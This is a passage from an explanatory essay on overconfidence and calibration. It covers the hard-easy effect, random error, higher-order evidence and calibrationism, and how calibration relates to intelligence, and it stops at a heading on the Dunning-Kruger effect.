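Quiz writers, however, like surprising questions. Rome is farther north than New York, but almost everyone gets this wrong when asked. If a quiz contains many questions like this, normally reliable cues will fail more often than usual, while people's confidence stays the same.

To test this, Gigerenzer and colleagues gave 80 students at the University of Konstanz 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study. They also gave them questions on 300 pairs formed from a random sample of West German cities.

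| Questions | Average confidence | Share right | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 66.7% | 52.9% | +13.8 points |
| Random city pairs | 70.8% | 71.7% | −0.9 points |

The psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky objected that the city questions were easier. When Gigerenzer and colleagues chose 50 city questions as hard as the general-knowledge ones, the overconfidence came back. This shows that the subject of the questions didn't cause the overconfidence, but it doesn't settle whether trickiness or difficulty did.

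The later collection by Juslin and colleagues suggests that both the difficulty of the questions and how they are chosen matter. When the sets were equally hard, random questions produced about half as much overconfidence as picked ones. Random choice doesn't always bring overconfidence close to zero. Dorst drew pairs of American cities at random and still found a gap of 12 points between confidence and accuracy.

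The Konstanz experiment also tests rationality in a way that does not depend on how tricky the questions were. After every 50 questions, the students estimated how many they had gotten right. A coherent person's estimate should equal the sum of her confidence levels in the individual answers.

| Per 50 questions | Number right | Number implied by confidence | Students' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
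| General knowledge | 26 | 33 | 25 |
| Random city pairs | 36 | 35 | 27 |

The students' estimates were about eight lower than their confidence implied on both kinds of question. On general knowledge, their estimates were accurate and their confidence was too high, whereas on the cities their confidence was accurate and their estimates were too low. Good calibration therefore doesn't prove rationality, because the students were almost perfectly calibrated about the cities, on average, while holding inconsistent beliefs.

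Gigerenzer (1991) argues in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* that overconfidence does not violate probability theory, because the probability of a single event differs from the frequency of many events. The same distinction could excuse the students' inconsistency. But it is hard to see what being 80 percent sure of an answer means if it has nothing to do with how often such answers are right.

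### Noise and luck

Juslin and colleagues credit a 1994 article by Erev, Wallsten and Budescu with drawing attention to another explanation, random error. Suppose a woman's evidence supports 65 percent confidence in 200 of her answers, 75 percent in another 200 and 85 percent in a final 200, and she gets exactly those shares right. But she uses the scale carelessly, reporting a number 10 points too high half the time and 10 points too low the other half.

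| Reported confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 100 | 65 | 65% |
| 65% | 100 | 75 | 75% |
| 75% | 200 | 150 | 75% |
| 85% | 100 | 75 | 75% |
| 95% | 100 | 85 | 85% |

She looks overconfident at the top of the scale and underconfident at the bottom, although her errors favor neither direction. She reports 95 percent only when an error has pushed her number up, so those answers are right less often than she says. This is regression to the mean. Extreme reports tend to contain large errors, so the true values usually lie closer to the middle.

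Harvey (1997) objected that people who explain overconfidence this way use the word to mean something quite different from what psychologists set out to explain. The example supports that objection in one respect, because the woman's average confidence and her accuracy are both 75 percent. Errors of this kind therefore cannot explain why average confidence exceeds accuracy over a whole test.

They can help explain the hard-easy effect, particularly when luck also affects people's scores. Juslin and colleagues imagine four sets of answers, all with 75 percent confidence and a long-run success rate of 75 percent. By chance, people get 80 percent right on two sets and 70 percent on the other two. The low-scoring sets look hard and show 5 points of overconfidence, while the high-scoring sets look easy and show 5 points of underconfidence. This happens because researchers use the same score both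 to decide how hard a set is and to calculate overconfidence.

The limits of the scale add to the effect, because reports can't go below 50 percent or above 100. Any error in reporting therefore makes someone who is only guessing look overconfident and someone who is certain look underconfident.

Juslin and colleagues corrected for both problems in 17 sets of results from their own laboratory. To remove the effect of luck, they used half the questions in each set to measure difficulty and the other half to measure overconfidence. After the corrections, a line fitted to the results predicted 3 points of overconfidence on sets where people got half the answers right, and 6 points of underconfidence where they got them all right. The uncorrected figures for random questions from all laboratories were 12 and 14. The remaining effect was not statistically significant, though Juslin and colleagues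 warn that errors in the two corrections could add up.

Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, worked out mathematically when the hard-easy effect should appear and concluded that all types of judges will show it in almost all cases. If so, finding the effect in a group of people is very weak evidence about how well they reason.

### Comparing people with simulated rational answers

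Dorst argues that we should expect even perfectly rational people to show a hard-easy effect, however they form their beliefs. After a test, the examiner knows the score, which the test-taker didn't know while answering. If the score was surprisingly low, the examiner should expect that fewer than 80 percent of the answers given with 80 percent confidence were right, even if that confidence was reasonable.

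To estimate the size of the effect, Dorst simulated a version of Bianca who reads every coin perfectly. The chance that her guess is right varies evenly from 50 to 100 percent, so on average she gets 75 percent right.

| Share right in a run | Bianca's average confidence |
|---|---|
| 60% | 72.7% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 77% |

A run with a low score usually contains more weakly biased coins and more bad luck than normal. Bianca can see the weak biases and lowers her confidence, but she can't foresee the bad luck. When she gets only 60 percent right, she is therefore overconfident by almost 13 points without making any mistake in reasoning.

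Dorst concludes that researchers should compare people with simulated rational test-takers instead of with perfect calibration. In the city test, people's accuracy rose less steeply with their confidence than the perfect Bianca's did. They therefore seemed to fall well short of perfect rationality, though by less than a comparison with perfect calibration would suggest.

Dorst then added random errors to Bianca's confidence. The results matched people's fairly closely when the errors had a standard deviation of 30 points, which is very large on a scale from 50 to 100. Someone with errors that big might be rational on average, but would often misjudge the evidence badly. This version also hardly ever scored as low as real people did. People got 45.2 percent of the hard questions right, but only 183 of 8 million runs had 51.5 percent or fewer right.

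A third version let the quality of the evidence vary, so that in some runs the coins landed as Bianca predicted less often than their markings indicated. This version produced very low scores more easily and matched the results well even when Bianca made no errors of her own. Dorst thought of applying it to the city test only after seeing the data, and advises taking the comparison "with several grains of salt".

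Misleading evidence could plausibly explain the results of the city test. People who were merely ignorant would get about half of two-answer questions right, so a score of 45 percent suggests that something misled them, although sorting the questions by their results also lowers the score. Many Americans have probably heard more about Seattle than about San Jose. But people who irrationally trusted a city's fame too much could have produced the same results. The simulations can't distinguish these explanations, because Dorst had to assume what the evidence supported. They show only that rational people could have produced these results.

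Dorst also assumes that a low overall score is not itself evidence of irrational confidence. The main psychological theories imply that people usually lean toward the answer a rational person would choose, even if too strongly. However, Koriat and colleagues found that people got 4 percentage points more answers right when they wrote down their reasons first, so some of their usual mistakes must have come from using their knowledge poorly. If low scores partly reflect bad reasoning, an examiner should not excuse all the overconfidence that comes with them.

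### Ranges, incentives and past mistakes

In a passage from their 1996 reply to Gigerenzer, quoted by Dorst, Kahneman and Tversky wrote that they "believe that subjective probability judgments should be calibrated", and described the disagreement as one about standards rather than facts. Calibration is a sensible aim, but the urn example shows that a person can miss it without being irrational. Their standard therefore does not by itself justify calling poorly calibrated people irrational.

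Better evidence of irrationality may come from asking people for a range that they are 90 percent sure contains some figure. These ranges often miss the figure half the time or more. Juslin and colleagues accept that people are more overconfident with ranges than with two-answer questions. They attribute most of the difference to the way random error affects ranges, and a modest part to people starting from a best guess and not moving far enough from it.

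Dorst points out that someone who gives a 90 percent range is 95 percent confident that the figure is above the bottom of the range and 95 percent confident that it is below the top. In the simulations of hard tests, at most 75 percent of the claims that rational people were 95 percent confident in were true. If each end of the range fails 25 percent of the time, the range misses 50 percent of the time, since a figure can't be both too low and too high.

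Another defense is that people are used to giving informative answers. A guest who says she will arrive at "about half past five" is more helpful than one who says "between five and eight", even though the second is more likely to be right. People may bring this habit into the laboratory and give a narrow range when the researcher wants a 90 percent range. They would then have misunderstood the question, and their answer would not show how confident they were.

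One objection to this defense is that people have no excuse for giving narrow ranges if they understand what a 90 percent range is and earn more by being calibrated. Few experiments have met those conditions. Gigerenzer and colleagues promised some of their students 20 marks or a bottle of champagne for the best performance, which made overconfidence slightly worse, but they never said what counted as the best performance. If people were paid for getting as close as possible to 90 percent of their ranges right, they could give nine absurdly wide ranges and one absurdly narrow one. The interval score that Gneiting and Raftery recommend avoids this problem.

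Even with suitable payments, a habit that works well in conversation might be worth keeping despite occasional errors. People asked to name the color of a printed word often read the word out instead, but nobody concludes that they would be better off reading less automatically. This argument justifies having the habit more than it justifies the answer given, since a person who knows that money depends on a true 90 percent range has good reason to make an exception.

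The results of Moore and Healy's quizzes are hard to explain in any of these ways. The students never had to name a range, so they had no reason to make one informative, and they were paid partly for honest answers. They were still overprecise on both easy and hard quizzes, whereas Dorst's explanation applies to hard tests. This is some of the best evidence that people really are more certain than they should be, although it comes from 82 students on one kind of task.

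Dorst thinks calibration scores are useful as "a great guide to how wrong your past judgments were", and so to how to do better in the future. In an earlier draft, Dorst (2021) advised, "Use calibration for deliberation, not for evaluation." Once Victor has seen his record, he should become less sure of his answers to hard questions, even if his evidence made his earlier confidence reasonable.

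## How far to doubt one's own reasoning

Aisha is flying a small plane and wants to know whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She reads her gauges and maps, does a long calculation and concludes that she has enough. Then she notices that she is high enough to risk hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs pilots' reasoning while leaving them feeling clear-headed. She knows that pilots who do this kind of calculation at this altitude get the right answer only half the time. In fact, Aisha made no mistake, and her readings make it 99 percent likely that she has enough fuel.

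Schoenfield (2018), in *An Accuracy Based Approach to Higher Order Evidence*, uses this version of a case by the philosopher Adam Elga to ask how confident Aisha should now be. Her gauge readings are direct evidence about the fuel. Her altitude is higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how reliable one's own reasoning is. A sleepless night, a disagreement with someone equally capable, or exam results like Victor's can also be higher-order evidence.

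Higher-order evidence is unusual because it is personal. If Aisha saw fuel leaking from a wing, anyone who knew about the leak would have a reason to think she might run out. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* explains, Aisha's altitude would give a colleague on the ground no reason to doubt their own calculation, even if it was the same as hers and used the same readings.

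Calibrationism is the view that a person's credence should equal the expected reliability of her judgment, which for Aisha is 50 percent. If she were unsure how reliable she was, she would average over the possibilities. For instance, if she thought there was an even chance that she was hypoxic, and that she would be right 50 percent of the time if she was and 98 percent if she wasn't, her expected reliability would be 74 percent.

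Calibrationists add that a person must estimate her reliability without relying on the calculation in question. In *A Dilemma for Calibrationism*, Schoenfield (2015) imagines a cocky pilot who ignores this condition. He reasons that he has enough fuel and concluded that he had enough, so this must be one of the times when a pilot gets it right. His reasoning is circular because it assumes the conclusion he is supposed to be checking.

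### Two versions of calibrationism

Calibrationists disagree about which claim should get the credence. Sliwa and Horowitz, in *Respecting All The Evidence*, compare two rules:

- **Guess calibration:** if a person concludes *p* from any evidence, her credence in *p* should equal her prior expected reliability about *p*. ("Prior" means estimated independently of the reasoning that led her to *p*.)
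- **Evidential calibration:** if a person's evidence favors *p* over its denial, her credence in *p* should equal the expected reliability of her educated guess that *p*.

The philosopher Roger White discussed guess calibration in 2009 without quite endorsing it. Sliwa and Horowitz proposed replacing it with evidential calibration. An educated guess is the answer a person would give if she had to choose, whether or not she believes it.

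Anton and Ana are doctors who must choose between dose A and dose B for a patient. They study the same test results, which strongly favor B. Anton concludes B, but Ana misreads the results and concludes A. Then the hospital's chef confesses that he put mind-altering mushrooms in their breakfast, and tells them that doctors in this state choose the right dose only 60 percent of the time. (The mushrooms were harmless, but none of them knows that.)

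| | Conclusion | Credence under guess calibration | Credence under evidential calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anton | B | 0.6 in B | 0.6 in B |
| Ana | A | 0.6 in A | 0.6 in B |

Under guess calibration, Anton and Ana end up equally rational, although he reasoned well and she reasoned badly. Sliwa and Horowitz think the problem is even clearer when nobody has reason for self-doubt. Suppose a doctor with a flawless record sees evidence that supports a claim to degree 0.8, but makes her first mistake and concludes that the claim is false. Under guess calibration, it is rational for her to be 80 percent confident in that wrong answer.

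Evidential calibration avoids this result, but Ana can't follow it. She thinks the evidence favors A, and she can't learn from the chef's confession that it actually favors B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that she has no way to know whether to be 60 percent confident in A or in B. If she could tell which, she would already have corrected her mistake.

Sliwa and Horowitz present their rule as a constraint on ideally rational people, so they could reply that Ana's inability to follow it is no objection. Similarly, a teacher marks a wrong sum as wrong even if the child can't see the error. The reply is a fair defense of evidential calibration as a way of grading Ana, but it leaves her without advice about what to do next.

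### Schoenfield's dilemma

Schoenfield argues that calibrationists face a dilemma, because guess calibration makes it too easy to be rational and there is no good reason to accept evidential calibration.

To support the objection that guess calibration makes it too easy for a belief to be rational, Schoenfield gives the example of someone who sees a coin land heads 100 times and commits the gambler's fallacy, deciding that the next toss will be tails. But the person may have an excellent record of simple reasoning about coins, at least when alert, and guess calibration would then make the belief rational. Most people have long records of success at ordinary reasoning, so many of their mistakes would be rational under this rule.

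Calibrationists could weaken the rule by saying that matching one's credence to one's reliability is necessary but not enough for being rational. Then no credence would be rational for Ana, because a credence of 0.6 in A goes against the evidence and any other credence breaks the rule. Some calibrationists instead accept the original consequence. In a dissertation, Steel (2015) argued that people should adjust their confidence to the higher-order evidence alone, whatever the other evidence supports.

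A different problem for evidential calibration is that it conflicts with the usual argument for calibrationism, which is that people should treat their own judgment as they would treat an instrument. If a thermometer is right 60 percent of the time and reads 53 degrees, someone with no other information should be 60 percent confident that it is 53 degrees, not 60 percent confident in whatever the temperature really is. Yet evidential calibration requires Ana to be 60 percent confident in B, even though her own judgment, whose reliability she has just learned, is A.

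Rules like evidential calibration can also lead people to correct the same error twice. In another of Schoenfield's examples, a parent is 80 percent confident that her child will win a dance competition, then learns that she has always been 20 points too confident in her children's talents. She concludes that the evidence must support 60 percent. If the rule is to hold a credence 20 points below what the evidence supports, she should drop to 40 percent, which is absurd.

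Schoenfield suggests treating calibrationism as a principle about how people should move from one thought to the next, rather than about which beliefs a body of evidence supports. On this view, Ana can reason well from her starting point by becoming 60 percent confident in A, even though her evidence supports B.

Bradley (2025), in *Higher-Order Evidence and Normative Contextualism*, reaches a similar result by distinguishing several senses of "ought". Asking someone to try her best to multiply 5 by 6 is different from asking her to multiply them correctly, though the difference shows only if she makes a mistake. Bradley argues that guess calibration is true of what people ought to believe given their own judgments, while evidential calibration is true of what they ought to believe given their total evidence.

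These replies remove the contradiction between the two rules, but the rules still aren't equally useful, because Ana can act only on guess calibration while the patient is waiting.

### Refusing to change one's mind

If both versions of calibrationism have such awkward consequences, perhaps Aisha should keep her original confidence. According to the steadfast view, higher-order evidence should not affect what she believes about the fuel. Her altitude doesn't change how much is in the tank. If her readings guarantee that she has enough, then her readings and her altitude together guarantee it too, so if she became less confident, she would be doubting something her evidence proves.

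The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* names Michael Titelbaum and Declan Smithies among the defenders of such views. The main objection is that the steadfast view seems to permit dogmatism. It would be reckless for Aisha to set out across the Pacific with a plane full of passengers after learning about the hypoxia. A steadfast philosopher can reply that only pilots who calculated correctly are entitled to stay confident. But a hypoxic pilot who had miscalculated would feel just as sure that she was right.

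Thomas Kelly once defended holding firm when equally capable people disagree, but he later moved to a more moderate position in which both kinds of evidence count. On this view, Aisha might lower her confidence but keep it above 50 percent, because her readings do favor having enough fuel.

Other philosophers say she should stay confident about the fuel but doubt that her evidence supports that confidence. Sliwa and Horowitz object that this would let people prove their own reliability far too easily. Suppose Anton calculates doses for 20 patients after the chef's confession and stays nearly certain of each. He can then conclude that he got all 20 right. Someone who is right 60 percent of the time would do that less than once in 27,000 tries, so Anton infers, without checking a single dose, that the mushrooms had no effect on him.

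### The conflict with Bayesian updating

The standard theory of how to learn from evidence also supports the steadfast view. Bayesians endorse conditionalization, the rule that people who learn something new should adopt the credences they already had on the supposition that it was true.

Suppose that on Sunday, at home and thinking clearly, Aisha asks herself how likely she is to have enough fuel on Monday if the gauges give certain readings and she is flying at a risky altitude. The altitude makes no difference to the fuel, so her answer should be 99 percent. On Monday she learns that both conditions hold. Conditionalization then requires her to be 99 percent confident that she has enough fuel, whereas calibrationism requires 50 percent.

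David Christensen, a defender of calibrationism, suggested that the conflict arises because Aisha's knowledge of the time has changed. On Sunday, the thought that she will be at risk on Monday gives her no reason to distrust her present thinking, but it does once she knows that it is Monday. Schoenfield argues, however, that the usual arguments from expected accuracy still favor the steadfast view even when evidence includes facts about what time it is.

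The standard for a policy in those arguments is how accurate people would be if they carried it out perfectly. Schoenfield proposes judging it instead by how accurate people would actually be if they planned to follow it, including when they fail to carry out the plan. For example, someone who has to leave the house at 10:30 but always runs late does better by planning to leave at 10.

The table gives the expected Brier scores (lower is better) for pilots at Aisha's altitude. Hypoxic pilots who plan to be steadfast are 99 percent confident in whatever they conclude, but half of their conclusions are wrong.

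| Plan | If carried out perfectly | If hypoxic pilots try to carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| Steadfast: 99% in what the readings support | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Calibrationist: 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Calibrationism is therefore the better plan for these pilots to make, although the steadfast plan would be far better if they could follow it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sophie Horowitz objects that judging plans by their results would also support plans that have nothing to do with evidence, such as eating a sandwich before thinking.

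Ye (2023), in *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism*, discusses two main problems for calibrationism. It seems to require people to ignore some of their evidence and to violate conditionalization. Ye proposes a new version, "Evidence-Discounting Calibrationism", and argues that it avoids the difficulties of the traditional one.

### Correcting confidence by a track record

The philosopher Sherrilyn Roush offers a different solution, in which people use Bayesian updating to correct their own confidence. On Roush's account, a person's credence works like the reading of an instrument that may be off by different amounts at different points on its scale, and her calibration curve shows how far off it is at each point. Roush's rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, is:

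P(*q* | P(*q*) = *x* and PR(*q* | P(*q*) = *x*) = *y*) = *y*

Here P is the person's credence and PR is objective probability. If her credence in *q* is *x*, and *q* has objective probability *y* when she has that credence, she should change her credence to *y*.

Roush derives the rule by assuming that credences should obey the laws of probability and that people should match their credences to what they take the objective chances to be. Under the second assumption, called the Principal Principle, someone who knows that a coin has a 70 percent chance of landing heads should be 70 percent confident that it will. A person then reaches the corrected credence by conditionalizing on what she knows about her confidence and her reliability.

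Ana can follow this rule without knowing what the evidence really favors. If she was 90 percent confident in A and learns that such conclusions are right 60 percent of the time, she lowers her confidence in A to 60 percent. The evidence still matters because it affects her initial confidence, which determines the point on the curve that applies. The correction can also go upward. Iris was 60 percent sure of exam answers that would have been right 75 percent of the time, so she should become more confident.

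Roush's rule does not make Ana as good a reasoner as Anton. If she often misreads test results, her record will eventually show it and she will have to lower her confidence further. But if this misreading was a rare slip, her good record won't reveal it.

Suppose Clara looks back at claims she held with 90 percent confidence and finds that 70 percent of them were true. She is now 90 percent confident in a new claim. If her record were endless and the new claim were just like the old ones, she should lower her confidence to 70 percent. But her record is finite, so she should lower it only part of the way, because some of the shortfall may be bad luck.

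A simple Bayesian method is to treat Clara's initial trust in herself as an imaginary record and add the real one to it. If she gives that trust the weight of 20 claims, 18 of them true, then:

corrected credence = (18 + number of real claims that were true) / (20 + number of real claims)

| Claims held at 90% | True | Corrected credence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 83% |
| 50 | 35 | 76% |
| 200 | 140 | 72% |
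| 1,000 | 700 | 70% |

The weight of 20 is a judgment call, and it matters most when the record is short. If Clara gave her initial trust the weight of 100 claims, 90 of them true, 50 real claims would lower that trust only to 83 percent, while 1,000 would lower it to about 72 percent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody could gather enough evidence in a lifetime to be certain of their own calibration curve, even for one claim in one set of circumstances.

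The correction also assumes that the new claim resembles the old ones. Suppose Clara has made 50 claims about geography, of which 45 were true, and 50 about medicine, of which 25 were true. Her overall hit rate is 70 percent, but that figure is wrong for both subjects. A record this long would justify keeping her confidence at 90 percent for her next claim about geography and lowering it to close to 50 percent for her next claim about medicine. She could divide her claims further, by difficulty or by how well she had slept, but each division leaves fewer claims in each group to learn from. And if the old questions were unusually tricky, like those in Dorst's argument about misleading tests, her record will make her look less reliable than she is on ordinary questions.

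How likely a person is to be right can depend even on which conclusion they reached. Suppose 95 percent of planes on Aisha's route carry enough fuel, and hypoxic pilots conclude "enough" or "not enough" at random. They are right half the time overall, but when they conclude "enough" they are right 95 percent of the time. If Aisha knew this, she should be 95 percent confident that she has enough fuel, although her calculation would provide no evidence. She needs the hit rate for pilots who reached her conclusion, which may be very different from the rate for all pilots at her altitude.

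Clara must also avoid correcting twice, as the dance parent did. After lowering a claim from 90 to 70 percent, she may remember that only 60 percent of the claims she used to hold at 70 percent were true, and be tempted to lower the new claim to 60. That record doesn't apply, because her first impression of those claims was less certain. To keep her records useful, she should write down her first impression next to the corrected figure.

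Finally, Clara needs a way to check her claims that does not depend on the reasoning she is testing. She can look up the population of a city, and Aisha can land and measure what is left in the tank. Some doubts are too broad to check this way. Elga argues that a person who set aside all her moral beliefs at once would have too little left to judge whether they were reliable, so she would have no basis for a correction in either direction.

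## Whether calibration is part of intelligence

Clara's records make her better calibrated, though she learns no geography or medicine from them. Whether they also make her more intelligent depends on what intelligence is, and there are at least three serious accounts of that.

### Three accounts of intelligence

Suppose Conrad and Edith attempt the same 100 hard problems. Conrad is certain of all 100 of his answers, and 90 are right. Edith can solve only 60, but she knows which 60 and passes on the rest.

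The psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in 1923 that intelligence is what the tests test. Most ability tests count right answers, so by this definition Conrad is the more intelligent, and his certainty doesn't matter. Even tests that penalize mistakes may not reward Edith for skipping questions. Until 2016 the SAT, an American college entrance exam, deducted a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a five-option question. A blind guess scored zero on average, so candidates could not expect to lose points by answering every question.

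Psychologists group tests of vocabulary, memory and reasoning together partly because people who do well on one tend to do well on the others. They call whatever these tests share general intelligence. If people with high scores were also well calibrated, a calibration test might belong with the rest.

In 2007, the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence differently, as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Under this definition, Edith's self-knowledge counts toward intelligence, but how much it counts depends on how serious the consequences of mistakes are.

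| Points lost per wrong answer | Conrad's score | Edith's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 60 |
| 1 | 80 | 60 |
| 3 | 60 | 60 |
| 9 | 0 | 60 |

Conrad does better than Edith when the penalty for mistakes is small and worse when it is large, so which of them is more intelligent depends on how much weight we give each environment. If Conrad could tell which ten of his answers were wrong, he would score 90 under every penalty. Calibration alone would help him less. If he learned only that he is right 90 percent of the time, he could avoid losses by passing on every question when the penalty was high, but he couldn't tell which answers to leave out.

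The psychologist Keith Stanovich treats intelligence and rationality as separate things. On his account, intelligence tests measure the mind's processing power, while rationality includes holding beliefs that fit the evidence. He coined the word "dysrationalia" for poor thinking in people of adequate intelligence, and he and his colleagues included a calibration test in their battery for measuring rational thinking. Conrad would then be highly intelligent and probably less rational than Edith. (Only probably, because a poor record is not always a sign of irrationality.)

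Stanovich's account seems closest to how most people would react to Conrad. They would call him brilliant but still want someone else to check his work. The goal-based account makes more sense when nobody checks the reasoner's work, because Conrad's ten mistakes would then affect whatever he does next. On either account, calibration is a separate skill from solving problems, and only evidence can show whether reasoners who are good at one tend to be good at the other.

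### Why confidence minus accuracy depends on ability

When a quiz is used to measure overconfidence by subtracting each person's accuracy from their confidence, high scorers will nearly always be less overconfident, because the same score is used to rank people and to calculate their overconfidence. This result is therefore weak evidence that calibration is part of intelligence.

Suppose everyone who takes a quiz is 70 percent confident on average, regardless of how much they know. Someone who gets half the questions right is overconfident by 20 points, and someone who gets 90 percent right is underconfident by 20. The correlation between score and overconfidence is −1, the strongest possible, even though nobody can tell how well they did.

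In general, let *r* be the correlation between people's confidence and their accuracy, and let *c* and *a* be the standard deviations of the two. Then:

correlation of overconfidence with accuracy = (*rc* − *a*) / √(*c*² + *a*² − 2*rca*)

The correlation between overconfidence and accuracy is zero only if confidence rises by one point, on average, for every extra point of accuracy, and it usually rises much less. Jin, Verhaeghen and Rahnev (2022), in *Across-subject correlation between confidence and accuracy*, combined 213 sets of results from 9,132 people and found a correlation of 0.22 between confidence and accuracy. If the two vary by the same amount, this implies a correlation of −0.62 between overconfidence and accuracy. A researcher could report that as a strong link between ability and calibration, even though it adds no information to the 0.22.

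Luck is part of the problem and also contributes to the hard-easy effect. Among people who are equally able and equally confident, those who score low by chance will look overconfident.

The same kind of mistake can make overconfidence look helpful. The Association for Psychological Science's *Inflated Confidence May Not Give Children a Learning Advantage After All* describes a reexamination of a 2007 study in which overconfident children seemed to learn more. The researchers simulated 1,000 children whose overconfidence had no effect on learning, analyzed them as the original study had, and found the same apparent advantage. For example, a child who has bad luck on the first task may look overconfident, then improve on the next task when her luck returns to normal.

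Researchers can remove the effect of luck by measuring ability on one test and overconfidence on another, but this leaves real differences in ability that aren't matched by differences in confidence. If everyone in a group is 70 percent confident, the weaker members will be more overconfident even on a quiz long enough to remove luck, although they know no less about themselves than the stronger members do. If the quiz were easy enough that everyone scored above 70 percent, the most able people would be the worst calibrated.

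### Intelligence and calibration in people

In *The Role of Individual Differences in the Accuracy of Confidence Judgments*, Pallier, Wilkinson and colleagues (2002) gave 520 US Air Force recruits tests of vocabulary, general knowledge, visualization and abstract reasoning. Each test had a multiple-choice and an open-ended version, and the recruits rated their confidence after every item. They were overconfident on all eight tests, by 5 to 24 points.

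| | Correlation with accuracy on the same tests | Correlation with accuracy on the other versions |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence on multiple-choice tests | −0.46 | −0.23 |
| Overconfidence on open-ended tests | −0.23 | −0.13 |

Using separate tests cut the apparent effect of ability roughly in half. The larger of the remaining correlations accounts for only about 5 percent of the differences in overconfidence. A recruit's general level of confidence mattered more. Confidence on one version of the tests had correlations of 0.35 and 0.55 with overconfidence on the other. Pallier and colleagues concluded that people have a habitual level of confidence that persists across tests and is largely independent of their ability.

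Results on the abstract reasoning test give some support to a link between calibration and ability. The puzzles contain no misleading facts, so tricky questions can't explain why the recruits were overconfident by 13 points. In earlier studies by the same laboratory, undergraduates were well calibrated on these puzzles and also scored higher. However, this comparison is also affected by how overconfidence is calculated. Accuracy is subtracted from confidence, so a group that solves more puzzles will look less overconfident at any given level of confidence.

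Jin and colleagues' correlation of 0.22 does not involve subtraction, but it measures only how far the more confident people in a group are also the more accurate ones at a particular task. A group in which everybody was overconfident by 15 points would still have a correlation of 1. If confidence and accuracy follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.22 means that the more confident of two people is also the more accurate about 57 percent of the time. The correlation was 0.35 for memory tasks, which raises this figure to 61 percent, but only 0.13 for judgments about sights and sounds.

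The correlation also depended on the answer scale. It was 0.26 when people chose from a few levels of confidence and 0.08 when they could mark any point on a continuous scale. Jin and colleagues suspect that people interpret fine scales in more varied ways, so that one person's 80 means the same as another's 65. If so, part of what looks like poor self-knowledge comes from people using the numbers differently.

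#### Good learners and their predictions

*Good Learners Are Poor Monitors* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that people who remembered more tended to be slightly worse at predicting which items they would remember. The paper reanalyzed 43 experiments in which 2,406 people studied words or pictures, predicted how likely they were to remember each one, and then took a memory test. The correlation between how much people remembered and how well their predictions separated remembered items from forgotten ones was −0.10.

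This is a result about discrimination, and it says nothing about whether good learners are too confident overall. The measure compares pairs of items, one remembered and one forgotten. A pair counts as concordant if the person gave the remembered item the higher prediction and as discordant if they gave it the lower one, and ties don't count:

gamma = (concordant − discordant) / (concordant + discordant)

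Suppose two students each predict which 10 of 20 words they will remember. The weaker student remembers 6 of those 10 and 1 of the others, which gives 54 concordant pairs, 4 discordant pairs and a gamma of 0.86. The stronger student remembers 9 of her 10 and 5 of the others. She remembers twice as many words in total, but her gamma is only 0.80 because she remembers so many of the words she expected to forget.

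Hu and colleagues found this kind of underconfidence in their data and think it explains at least part of the negative correlation. They also tested 102 students on separate tasks, measuring learning with paintings and predictions with Swahili words, and found a correlation of −0.23 between the two measures. A further experiment with 481 adults gave similar results.

Earlier studies had mostly reported that good learners judge their own learning more accurately. Many of those studies used multiple-choice tests, where a student can rightly say she hasn't learned something and then guess the correct answer. Her prediction then looks wrong, and weaker students guess more often. Hu and colleagues avoided this problem by using only experiments in which people had to recall the answers. Their main correlation is still tiny, accounting for about 1 percent of the differences between people, and memory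 for words and pictures is only one part of what intelligence tests measure.

#### IQ and predictions about survival

The best evidence that intelligent people estimate probabilities better comes from *IQ, Genes, and Miscalibrated Expectations* (Dawson, 2025), which studied 3,946 English people over 50. In up to nine rounds of interviews, they estimated their chances of living to a certain age, such as 75 or 85. Dawson compared these estimates with official life tables and measured IQ with memory, number and language tasks.

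Dolan (2025), in *People with higher intelligence make more accurate predictions about their lifespan*, reports that an increase of one standard deviation in IQ (15 points on the usual scale) was associated with errors nearly 20 percent smaller. According to ScienceBlog's *Higher IQ Predicts Better Life Decisions*, the predicted error was 26 percentage points for people two standard deviations below the average IQ and 12 points for those two above it. People with lower IQs made larger errors in both directions, and their answers varied more from one interview to the next.

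The figure of nearly 20 percent seems to match Dawson's genetic analysis better than a direct comparison of test scores. Children inherit a random selection of their parents' genes, so variants linked to IQ can serve as a natural experiment if they affect people's forecasts only through IQ. That condition may not hold, because these variants may also affect schooling or health. In Dawson's further checks, the genetic method mostly gave reductions of 14 to 21 percent, while comparing people directly by their test scores gave reductions of 7 to 14 percent.

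Dawson did not measure calibration in the strict sense, which would have required taking everyone who gave themselves a 60 percent chance, for example, and counting how many reached the age in question. A 70-year-old with a serious illness may have good reason to give herself a 10 percent chance of reaching 85, but her estimate will be far from the figure in the tables. Dawson adjusted for health, lifestyle and how long people's parents lived, but no survey can record everything a person knows about her own body. Someone who knew exactly who would survive would only ever say 0 or 100 percent. She would be perfectly calibrated, but would appear to be one of the worst forecasters when her estimates were compared with the tables.

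Conversely, anyone who had memorized the tables would make no errors by this measure. The results may therefore show that people with higher IQs know more about typical lifespans, or are more comfortable with percentages. Both help with retirement planning, but neither is the same as knowing the limits of one's knowledge.

An earlier study, Dawson's *Looking on the (B)right Side of Life* (2023), compared the financial expectations of 36,312 people in the UK with what actually happened over a decade, and found that those with lower cognitive ability were more unrealistically optimistic. *Higher levels of financial optimism* (2023) reports that the study's highest scorers on cognitive ability were 22 percent more likely to be realists than the lowest. But Dawson measured optimism by subtracting results from expectations. If able people's finances tend to turn out better and their expectations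 are no higher, they will look more realistic for the same reason that high scorers on a quiz look less overconfident.

### The Dunning-Kruger effect

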